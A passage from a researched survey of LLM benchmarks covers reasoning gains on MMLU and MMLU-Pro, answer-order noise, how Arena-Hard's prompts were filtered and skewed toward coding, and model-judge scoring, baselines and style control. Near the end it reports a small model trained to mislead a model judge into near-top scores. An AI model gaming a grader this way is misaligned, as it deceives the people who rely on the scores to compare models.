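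In this study, pooling widened the gap between first and fifth place on MMLU-Pro from 20.7 to 33.4 points. But the models were already far apart, only one scored near 90%, and all ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Whether pooling would separate several top models running at higher reasoning settings remains untested.

### Answering directly or reasoning first

If MMLU mostly tests recall, a model that gets better at reasoning will gain little on it. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's scores when it answers immediately and when it writes out its reasoning first. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *MMLU-Pro*, which introduced a harder test.

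| | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning | Gain, in points | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 1.5 | 53.5% | 72.6% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | −0.2 | 48.4% | 63.7% | 15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 1.4 | 47.5% | 55.7% | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | −3.9 | 31.5% | 35.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | −3.6 | 27.0% | 33.7% | 6.7 |

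Reasoning made little difference to the larger models' scores on MMLU and lowered those of the two smallest. On MMLU-Pro, it helped all five models, especially the best ones.

The MMLU questions that did benefit were mostly mathematical. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models and sorted the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions in the equals-sign group accounted for up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU and most of the gain on MMLU-Pro. The sign is a rough marker, because a question counts as mathematical if the model writes out a calculation in its response. Sprague and colleagues also mention MMLU's moral scenarios subject, where reasoning may help because each question requires judging two separate situations.

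Newer results show larger gains from reasoning on MMLU for some models. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 7.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 6.5, but Qwen2.5 7B's by only 1.0. Their sample gives abstract algebra, which has 100 questions in the full test, as much weight as the largest subjects, so it probably overstates the gain on MMLU as a whole. A minority of MMLU questions do take several steps.

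Written reasoning also affected how well the two tests separated the strongest models of 2024. When the models answered directly, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 0.5 points on MMLU and 5.1 on MMLU-Pro. With written reasoning, the leads were 2.2 and 8.9 points. More than half of the MMLU-Pro lead was therefore present without it. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in several ways, including the removal of easy questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of multi-step problems.

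Written reasoning can raise a multiple-choice score by helping a model solve the question or by helping it exploit the options. To separate these effects, Raman and colleagues had some models reason about the question before seeing the options, then pick a letter as soon as the options appeared. Multiple-choice scores obtained this way were a good guide to how well the models answered in their own words. Scores were inflated when models could reason while seeing the options, as they could in Wang and colleagues' test. GPT-4o's gain of 19.1 points therefore doesn't mean that 19.1% of MMLU-Pro requires multi-step reasoning.

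The benefit of writing out the steps also depends on the model. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly. In Eltahir and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which used a somewhat different procedure, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% when answering directly. Greater ability and exposure to the questions could both have contributed to the higher score. Later models may easily answer questions that earlier ones could answer only after writing out their reasoning, so a test that requires several steps can saturate too.

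### The order of the options

Reordering the options doesn't change the question or the correct answer, so ideally it would never change a model's choice. Hanna and Feng moved the options in MMLU questions through every position in turn. The model's choice changed at least once on 20% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5 7B and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Total scores change much less, because some answers switch from wrong to right while others switch from right to wrong. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reports that shuffling the options in six medical tests changed DeepSeek-V3's average score from 66.7% to 67.0%, and a second model's by 0.6 points. Option order therefore mainly adds noise, which testers can reduce by averaging over several orders.

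Written reasoning doesn't reliably remove this noise. It reduced the share of unstable answers from 20% to 13% for GPT-4.1 mini but left it above 50% for Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning did reduce Llama's position bias: its success rate became almost the same wherever the right answer was placed, whereas it had varied noticeably without reasoning.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the order of the options. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11. On MMLU-Pro, it varied by about 2 points.

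### Why the format can matter without predicting saturation

The experiments show that answer options raise scores and can hide differences between models. But among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues compared, those with fixed answer options were no more saturated than open-ended ones. Both findings can be true because the experiments compare the same questions in two formats, while Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks with different questions.

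Writers of new benchmarks usually aim for questions that current models get wrong. They can make up for the easier multiple-choice format by writing harder questions, as in GPQA. Open-format questions may still be easy. The top five models on Math-500, which has no options to eliminate, all scored above 98%. Across many benchmarks, differences in question difficulty could hide the effect of the format.

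The format also has less to hide once models know nearly all the answers. Suppose that models can eliminate enough options to get half of the questions they don't know right:

| | Answers the models know | Gap | Multiple-choice scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 70% and 60% | 10 points | 85% and 80% | 5 points |
| Easy test | 98% and 96% | 2 points | 99% and 98% | 1 point |

Eliminating wrong options halves the gap between the models on both tests. On the easy test, removing the options would widen the gap by only one point, and the models would still score close together because both can answer almost every question without them.

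The leaderboard comparison was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, so multiple choice may well shorten a benchmark's useful life somewhat. For MMLU, the experiments suggest that the format narrows the gaps between strong models but is not the main reason they are small.

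## Content studies of crowdsourced questions: what Arena-Hard asks and leaves out

The choice of requests in Arena-Hard limits what it can detect. It contains 500 requests selected from 200,000, and most of those 500 are about programming.

### How a filter chose the prompts

Much of what people type into Chatbot Arena is no help in ranking models. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, noticed that many first-time visitors simply type a greeting. Limiting how often the most common prompts could count removed about 8.6% of the votes. To find the useful prompts for Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues built an automatic filter called BenchBuilder, which works in five steps:

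1. Take 200,000 Arena prompts and remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and everything that isn't in English.
2. Group the prompts by similarity of meaning, which gives about 4,000 topic clusters.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo decide which of seven qualities each prompt has: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The prompt scores one point for each.
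4. Discard prompts that score below 6 and clusters that average below 5. More than 500 clusters remain.
5. Choose 250 of those clusters at random and take two prompts from each.

The earlier LMSYS announcement gives a stricter cut-off for clusters, an average of at least 6. A cluster about image-processing software averaged 5.5, so it qualifies only under the looser cut-off.

The cut-off for single prompts, a score of at least 6 out of 7, excludes most of them. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts scored by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17.9% scored at least 6 and only 0.2% scored 7, so nearly every prompt that passes lacks exactly one quality. A request that needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy can score at most 5, however demanding it is in other ways.

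Arena-Hard's selection criteria rule out most creative writing. One example that Li, Chiang and Dunlap published is a request for the opening of a short story about a man with an iPhone who is transported to the 1930s. It scored 3, for specificity, creativity and real-world application. Four other examples scored 6, lacking only creativity. They were requests for a solved integral, a graphics program, a server configuration and a recipe for a nutrient solution to grow lettuce at home. A request can pass without involving code, as the lettuce prompt did, but it still has to be technical.

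The scores are also approximate, and no people checked the labels behind them. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts with the majority verdict of three other models and found 85.6% agreement. If that figure is per label, about one of each prompt's seven labels is disputed on average, which is enough to move a prompt across the cut-off.

Taking two prompts from every cluster stops any single topic from dominating, but it doesn't balance the kinds of task. Programming splits into many small topics, while other kinds of use may each form a single large topic. In an earlier grouping of Arena prompts in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), poetry writing was a single cluster with 1.1% of all prompts, while game programming in Python, database queries and multi-threading in C++ each had their own cluster with 0.2% or 0.3%. With two prompts per cluster,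 those three programming topics would get six places and poetry two, even if all the poetry prompts passed the filter.

### What the 500 prompts are about

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the prompts of several benchmarks into 12 kinds of task. Coding and debugging made up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended prompts, and a model judge also grades the responses. Only 6% of its prompts involve coding and 3% mathematics, while more than half ask for information. Some are trivial, such as a request for the capital of Australia, and more than 20 ask for recipes.

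Lin and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark, so they had a reason to stress these imbalances. But Arena-Hard's developers also describe it as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving, and they acknowledge that the seven qualities may favour technical fields.

The Arena's own traffic is much less technical. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, gives these shares for recent prompts:

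| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| More than one turn | 17.8% |
| Long prompts | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

The categories overlap, so a difficult programming request counts in at least two of them. Coding's share of Arena-Hard is more than twice its share here, and the filter probably increased it by an even larger factor. Arena-Hard's prompts date from before April 2024, and Li, Chiang and colleagues found in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that coding's share of Arena prompts had been rising since the site opened in 2023. The Arena also counts coding loosely, from signs such as blocks of code or the names of programming languages.

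Just over half of the 2025 prompts were in English, so the first step of a filter like Arena-Hard's would now discard nearly half of them for their language alone. Models that differ mainly in how well they handle Russian or Chinese, or keep track of a long conversation, could get the same score.

### Who writes the prompts

Even a random sample of Arena prompts would reflect the people who use the site, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 users by January 2024 and guessed that most were hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the public voting log identifies voters only by a scrambled code derived from their network address. The log includes the language of each prompt, but not the voter's age, occupation or education.

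The closest thing to a demographic study is *Search Arena* (2025), which covers a related site for models that search the web. It traced the connections of 11,650 users to 136 countries by IP address. The United States had the largest share of users, at 18.7%, followed by Russia at 9.9%, Germany at 5.9% and China at 5.5%. These figures don't show what people use chatbots for.

People may also behave differently on a site built for comparing models. The report on the French government's arena, *compar:IA* (2026), says its volunteers tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. It warns that visitors to such sites may write short, simplified prompts to test a model instead of asking what they would ask for a real task. If the same is true of Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard contains puzzles people set to test models as well as problems they needed to solve.

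The voters' standards have changed, but this seems to have had little effect on the order of the models. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes in which the voter called both answers bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. But among votes in which the voter picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. Even if the rankings are stable, the enthusiasts who vote could still differ from the wider public.

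### Why prompts that separate models tend to be technical

Arena-Hard was designed to use prompts on which a better model gives a visibly better answer, and in 2024 those were disproportionately technical. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Game programming in Python | 96.7% |
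| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% |
| Database queries | 73.3% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% |
| Wordplay and linguistic analysis | 58.3% |
| Travel planning | 58.3% |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% |

With 30 prompts, chance typically shifts a win rate near 60% by about nine points. The gap between game programming and travel planning is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the last five topics is uncertain. Basic Python did no better than poetry, which suggests that a task's difficulty matters more than whether it involves code.

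When two models split travel prompts close to 50-50, they may plan holidays equally well, in which case those prompts are useless for ranking them. Or one model's plans may be better in ways that the judge misses or that readers would disagree about. A broken program is easier to recognise than a dull itinerary, so selecting prompts with clear winners also favours tasks where quality is easy to judge.

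The quality score favors the same kind of prompt. Clusters about game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while one about flirting by text message scored low. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and found that GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B grew with the score, as did Claude 3 Sonnet's lead over Haiku and Mistral Large's over Mixtral.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens when people keep selecting prompts this way. In the simulation, each model has a level m for every skill, and each prompt has a set of weights p that says how much it draws on each one. Model i's advantage over model j on a prompt is

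p · (mᵢ − mⱼ)

that is, the difference between the models in each skill, multiplied by the prompt's weight for that skill and added up. A prompt's power to separate models is the average size of this advantage, ignoring its sign, over all pairs of models. Suppose three models have coding levels of 1, 5 and 9 and writing levels of 4, 5 and 6. A pure coding prompt then separates them four times as well as a pure writing prompt, so anyone who picks the prompts with the most separation will pick coding every time.

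Liu and colleagues then added models one at a time, each of which beat all the others on the existing prompts. In some runs, they also added a prompt at each step, choosing whichever of 64 candidates best separated the models. Over 32 trials, the models became increasingly specialised in the skills that happened to be common among the first prompts. Adding prompts this way increased this specialisation and made the prompts less varied. A rating method that discounts near-duplicate prompts kept both the models and the prompts more diverse.

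Unlike real developers, the simulated ones care only about their rating. Liu and colleagues also present their selection rule as the one behind Arena-Hard, but BenchBuilder selects prompts by the seven qualities and never measures how well each prompt separates models. The pressure on Arena-Hard was therefore less direct than in the simulation.

How well a question separated models also depended on the models of the time. Hard programming requests separated GPT-4 from Llama 2 70B because GPT-4 could do the task and Llama 2 70B usually couldn't. Once all the leading models can write a working game, asking for one separates them no better than asking for a travel plan did in 2024.

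### How much the selection improved the ranking

Li and colleagues tested the filter by comparing the prompts it selected with random ones. They compared Arena-Hard with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts. They also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, took two prompts from each of the 125 highest-scoring clusters, and compared these 250 with 250 random WildChat prompts.

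| | Separability | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| WildChat, random | 75.6% | 36.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| Arena, random set 1 | 74.7% | 57.5% |
| Arena, random set 2 | 76.3% | 66.1% |

Separability counts the model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap, regardless of which model ranks higher. Agreement also depends on the order, and it covers only the pairs that Arena voters could separate. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark confidently ranks the two models in the same order as the voters, −1 if it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if it doesn't rank them confidently.

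The WildChat percentages fit a comparison of ten models, which form 45 pairs. On that reading, the random prompts separated 34 pairs and the selected prompts separated 39. Of the 44 pairs that voters could separate, the random prompts put 25 in the voters' order and nine in the opposite order, while the selected prompts put 39 in the voters' order and reversed none. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting confident mistakes rather than from separating more models.

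These comparisons show that the filter beats no filter, but not that a hard set of prompts has to be narrow, because neither control was both difficult and varied. WildBench itself comes closest to such a set. Lin and colleagues also started from WildChat, but they dropped only the tasks that three strong models all rated as easy or very easy. They then sampled the rest to keep the mix of tasks close to that of the original conversations, and reviewed the tasks by hand, which left 1,024.

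WildBench scores correlated at 0.95 with the Arena's human ratings on hard prompts, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. A natural mix of tasks can evidently reproduce the voters' ranking at least as well as Arena-Hard's narrower set. But WildBench also has twice as many prompts and gives its judge a checklist for each one, and either could explain the higher correlation. A fair test of whether variety helps would compare a narrow set and a varied set of the same size and difficulty, graded in the same way.

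### When the order depends on the task

A narrow set of prompts can mislead because the best model for programming isn't always the best for other tasks. Lin and colleagues give an example, comparing Llama 3 70B with a much smaller 8B model that had received extra training on which answers people prefer.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 41.1 | 60.4 |
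| Llama 3 8B with extra training | 44.7 | 33.8 | 53.9 |

The small model beats the large one by ten points on AlpacaEval, where over half the prompts ask for information, but loses by seven on Arena-Hard. On WildBench, it did about as well as the large model on information-seeking and creative tasks, so it must have lost ground on the other kinds of task. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to AlpacaEval's mix of tasks and partly to its grading instructions.

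Rankings based on human votes shift in similar ways, so model judges can't be the only cause. In the Arena's ranking for hard prompts, introduced in May 2024, Llama 3 8B fell well below an early GPT-4 that it had roughly matched on English prompts overall. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, the rankings for coding, mathematics and hard prompts were more similar to one another than to the ranking for creative writing. OpenAI's o1-mini did well in mathematics and poorly in creative writing compared with models of similar overall strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro was strong in creative writing and weak in coding.

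All these rankings still correlated fairly strongly with one another. A model that is much better at coding is usually better at writing too, so a narrow test can sort a wide range of models reasonably well. Among the leading models, the overall differences are smaller, so strength in one area can decide the order.

Arena-Hard also matches the Arena's votes on hard prompts more closely than its votes overall. Its agreement with the Arena's ranking was 98.6% for hard English prompts and 90.9% for all English prompts. Relying on it does little harm when choosing a model to write software but could mislead someone who needs one to draft speeches.

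### The creative-writing prompts in version 2.0

The second version of Arena-Hard, from 2025, partly corrects the imbalance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a language model that its developers tested on version 2.0, describes a set of 500 difficult prompts, mainly in software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. The Arena counts a prompt as creative writing if it calls for originality or emotional expression, such as a request for a sarcastic thank-you email rather than an ordinary one.

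A third of the prompts in Arena-Hard version 2.0 are for creative writing, compared with about 12% of the Arena's prompts that year. Version 2.0 has no separate set for other everyday uses, such as planning a trip or getting advice.

The two parts rank models quite differently. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists results for both, adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers. The ranks below are among the 27 ordinary models scored on both parts. Win rates can't be compared across the parts because each uses a different baseline model, so the comparison here uses ranks.

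| | Hard prompts | Rank | Creative writing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.8% | 1 | 92.4% | 1 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 81.2% | 2 | 79.8% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 66.1% | 4 | 55.5% | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 5 | 78.6% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 12 | 89.2% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0% | 24 | 68.8% | 11 (tied) |

Across all 27 models, the rankings for hard prompts and creative writing have a correlation of 0.77. But only two of the top five on hard prompts, o3 and o4-mini at high effort, are also in the top five for creative writing. A single combined score would hide the difference between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each of which is far ahead of the other on one part.

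The writing prompts also separated strong models well. Among the top five models on each part, the confidence intervals did not overlap for all ten pairs on the hard prompts and nine of ten on creative writing, which had half as many prompts. So prompts don't have to be technical to produce clear differences in score. Checking whether those differences match readers' preferences is harder for a poem than for a program, which can be run to see if it works.

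## Experiments with model judges: how well Arena-Hard separates models

Arena-Hard has no answer key, so a model's score depends on the prompts, the judge and the baseline answers. Researchers have swapped the judge or the baseline while keeping the tested models' answers the same, which shows how much each affects the ranking.

### From verdicts to a score

As Li and colleagues describe it, the judge first writes its own answer to each of the 500 prompts. It then compares the two models' answers and picks one of five verdicts: either answer is much better, either is slightly better, or the two are about equal. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the judge repeats each comparison with the order reversed, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

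According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one and a tie as half a win. A model with four strong wins, two slight wins, two ties, one slight loss and one strong loss would therefore have 15 wins and 5 losses, a win rate of 75%.

Arena-Hard then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings. Each language model i gets a strength βᵢ, and its chance of beating model j depends only on the difference in strength:

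P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The fit finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The curve has the same shape as the item response curve, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Because every model is compared with the same baseline, the basic fit reproduces the weighted win rate. A model with a 75% win rate is about 1.1 units stronger than the baseline.

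Li and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in each model's score by bootstrapping. They draw comparisons at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. After 100 rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its confidence interval.

### What 87.4% separability means

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, on 20 models (190 pairs). They compared Arena-Hard with AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, an older test in which a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

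| | Separability | Pairs separated, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 166 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 85.8% | 163 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 83.2% | 158 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 |

MT-Bench's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so a benchmark can get the overall order roughly right while leaving most pairs undecided.

Most pairs were easy to separate because the 20 models differed greatly in strength. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's page with its November 2024 leaderboard, lists scores from 8.6% for Vicuna-33B, a small open model from 2023, to 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. Six of the 20 models scored between 22.8% and 24.8%, and their intervals all overlap one another. Pairs among these six make up 15 of the 24 that Arena-Hard failed to separate.

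Separability was lower among the leading models on the November 2024 list. Six of the ten pairs among the top five models had intervals that did not overlap, as did about two thirds of the pairs among the top ten.

Even these figures may be too high, because the published intervals look too narrow. The interval for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 90.4%, extends about 1.2 points either way, while the formula for 500 independent wins or losses gives 2.6 points at that score. Ties can legitimately narrow an interval, but the bootstrap may also narrow it by resampling the two verdicts on each prompt as if they were unrelated. Separability on the same 20 models rose from 80.5% with one verdict per prompt to 87.4% with two. Some of that increase is a real reduction in noise, and some may come from counting related verdicts as independent.

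### The limit set by a fixed baseline

The baseline stays the same while the tested models improve, so scores eventually cluster near 100%. Two models that win 95% and 96% of their comparisons differ by about five prompts in 500. This gap corresponds to 0.23 units on the Bradley-Terry scale. Two models with the same difference in strength near the baseline's level would score 50% and 55.8%.

If each prompt counts as either a win or a loss, the one-point gap is 0.8 standard errors and the 5.8-point gap is 1.8 standard errors. Separating the stronger pair takes about six times as many prompts as separating the weaker pair. A very weak baseline makes strong models harder to separate, as very easy questions do on MMLU.

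Scores on Arena-Hard's first version quickly approached this limit. GPT-4 Turbo led the original 20 models with 82.6%, and by November 2024 o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, had reached 92.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, from 2025, has the highest score on LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* list of self-reported developer results, at 95.6%.

The scoring rule also brings the limit closer. A model that is slightly better than the baseline on every prompt scores 100%, and so does one that is much better on every prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* avoids this by averaging the verdicts on a graded scale. A model gets 100% for a prompt only if the judge strongly prefers its answer in both orders, and 75% if the preference is slight both times. The page covers 72 models, and its top five are the same as on the official list:

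| | Official score | Average on the graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.0% | 79.1% |
| o1-preview | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Athene-V2-Chat | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 84.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 85.2% | 71.4% |

The graded scale leaves more room at the top, but it does not separate the last three models. They are 0.2 points apart, which is how much a model's score would change if its result on one prompt went from the worst possible to the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is third by the official rule and fifth on the graded scale, so the choice of scoring rule can change the order.

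Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how the baseline affects the ranking. They had a judge compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard version 2.0. They then checked how well comparisons with a single baseline recovered the resulting order, using each model as the baseline in turn.

Models of middling ability made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, only about five of the 231 pairs of models were ordered differently than in the full comparison. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, as the baseline, about 21 pairs were. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so a win-or-loss result on those prompts could not show which of the others was better.

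A prompt helps to compare two models only if their verdicts against the baseline differ. On average, this was true of 45% of prompts when o3 was the baseline and 61% when it was o3-mini, the highest share for any of the 22. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting the better model in a one-sided test:

| Better model's share of the prompts on which verdicts differ | Prompts needed, o3-mini as baseline | Prompts needed, o3 as baseline |
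|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 110 | 149 |

Version 2.0 has enough prompts to detect a 60–40 advantage, but not a 55–45 one, even with the best baseline. Accounting for how strongly the judge preferred each answer helps a little. With a baseline of average quality, it reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a 55–45 advantage from 1,143 to 930.

Comparing the leading models directly with one another avoids the problem of a baseline far from them in ability. A long leaderboard would need many more comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The top five need only ten sets of comparisons, instead of five against a baseline.

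### Longer answers and style control

A judge may also reward an answer for its length or layout. Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B different style instructions, then scoring its answers with and without *style control*, a statistical correction for length and formatting. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

| Instruction | Average length | Ordinary score | Score with style control |
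|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Use as much formatting as possible | 601 | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3% | 39.5% |
| Never use formatting | 522 | 37.5% | 39.9% |

Asking for more detail raised the ordinary score by nine points, more than the gap between first and fifth place in November 2024. With style control, the detailed answers scored slightly below the normal ones. The instruction raised other models' scores much less, by 1.4 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

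Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ·z)))

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and γ measures how much each difference affects the verdict. The length difference is divided by the combined length of the answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. The fit estimates γ together with the models' strengths, and the adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style.

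After the correction, o1-mini's score in the November 2024 ranking dropped from 92.0% to 79.3%, which moved it from first place to fourth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. On average, o1-mini's answers were about twice as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The adjusted order may not be the right one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control for human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and they point out that a longer answer can also be better, for instance when it explains its reasoning. In that case, style control may remove credit that a model deserves. It also removed only part of the effect when Gemini 1.5 Flash had to avoid formatting. The model's score fell by 17 points without style control and by 13 with it. Its answers were also shorter, so they may have lost useful content.

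### How much the judge matters

Li and colleagues ranked the same 20 models with four judges and with a combination of two. Agreement here rises with confident rankings that match the human voters' order and falls with confident reversals.

| Judge | Separability | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% |
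| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 89.5% | 91.5% |

Separability varied by only six points across the four single judges, but agreement varied by 25. Claude 3 Opus separated slightly more pairs than Gemini 1.5 Pro but agreed with the voters much less. High separability is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark ranks the models correctly.

A judge may introduce error by favoring models from its own developer. GPT-4 Turbo ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did, and four Claude models an average of one place lower. The combined judge did not show this pattern. This is only a hint of bias, because the comparison covers nine models and the shifts are one or two places, but a shift of one place can change the order of the top models.

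The judge can also be weaker than the models it grades. In the version 2.0 results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the default judge, GPT-4.1, scores about 26 points below o3 on the hard prompts. A small model can grade well in answer matching because it has a reference answer, but Arena-Hard's judge has only its own attempt, which may be wrong on hard problems.

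Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a small judge did worse, but they did not isolate the effect of a judge being weaker than the models it compares. When every model faced every other, Qwen3 8B, the smallest of their five judges, ordered about a third of the model pairs differently from the Arena's human ranking. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, reversed about a quarter. Part of that disagreement must come from the prompts, because the human ranking covered all kinds of requests. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

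Training a model against a judge can make scores even less reliable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, trained to score well with another model judge. It scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3, and 90.8% on creative writing. The paper attributes these scores to answers that mislead judges rather than better answers. Style control did not prevent this, so a high score from a model judge does not by itself show that a model is strong.

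### The same judge on a second run

Yorke measured a judge's consistency by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. Yorke fixed the judge's version and set its temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero. These settings do not make the output of a model that runs on a company's servers fully repeatable.

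In three identical runs in October 2026, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8%, 54.0% and 53.5% on an evenly spaced scale. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Most moved into or out of a tie, and only 2% switched winners. The score stayed fairly stable because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

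These rates are probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores. Verdicts also changed much more often on close calls, with a rerun changing 43% of exact ties and about 5% of verdicts with a clear winner. Strong models that answer most prompts equally well will produce many close calls, so the judge will be least consistent when a leaderboard has to rank those models.

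A one-point change can matter when models score close together. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own scoring rule to rank GPT-4.1 mini against the published results for 27 other models. It came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs. Averaging several runs would reduce this noise but would not remove a bias that all the runs share.

Changing the judge or its instructions had larger effects. In a separate experiment in May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same total score as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on 38% of the prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the total was four points lower. When GPT-4.1 had shorter instructions and had to give a verdict without explaining it, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

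Yorke could check a few verdicts against the facts. One prompt asked for a program and supplied three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but the standard judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. A repeat three months later reversed the verdict. This single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

Inconsistent judging makes models harder to separate, although a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scored judges on how consistent their comparisons were and found that the less consistent ones tended to produce wider confidence intervals on Arena-Hard.

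### Whether version 2.0 restored separation

Version 2.0 replaced the baseline and the judges and added creative writing prompts. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes software for running such benchmarks, lists both set-ups. The table's scores for version 2.0's hard prompts include style control, but the 92.0% for the first version does not.

| | First version | Version 2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
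| Baseline | GPT-4, March 2023 version | o3-mini |
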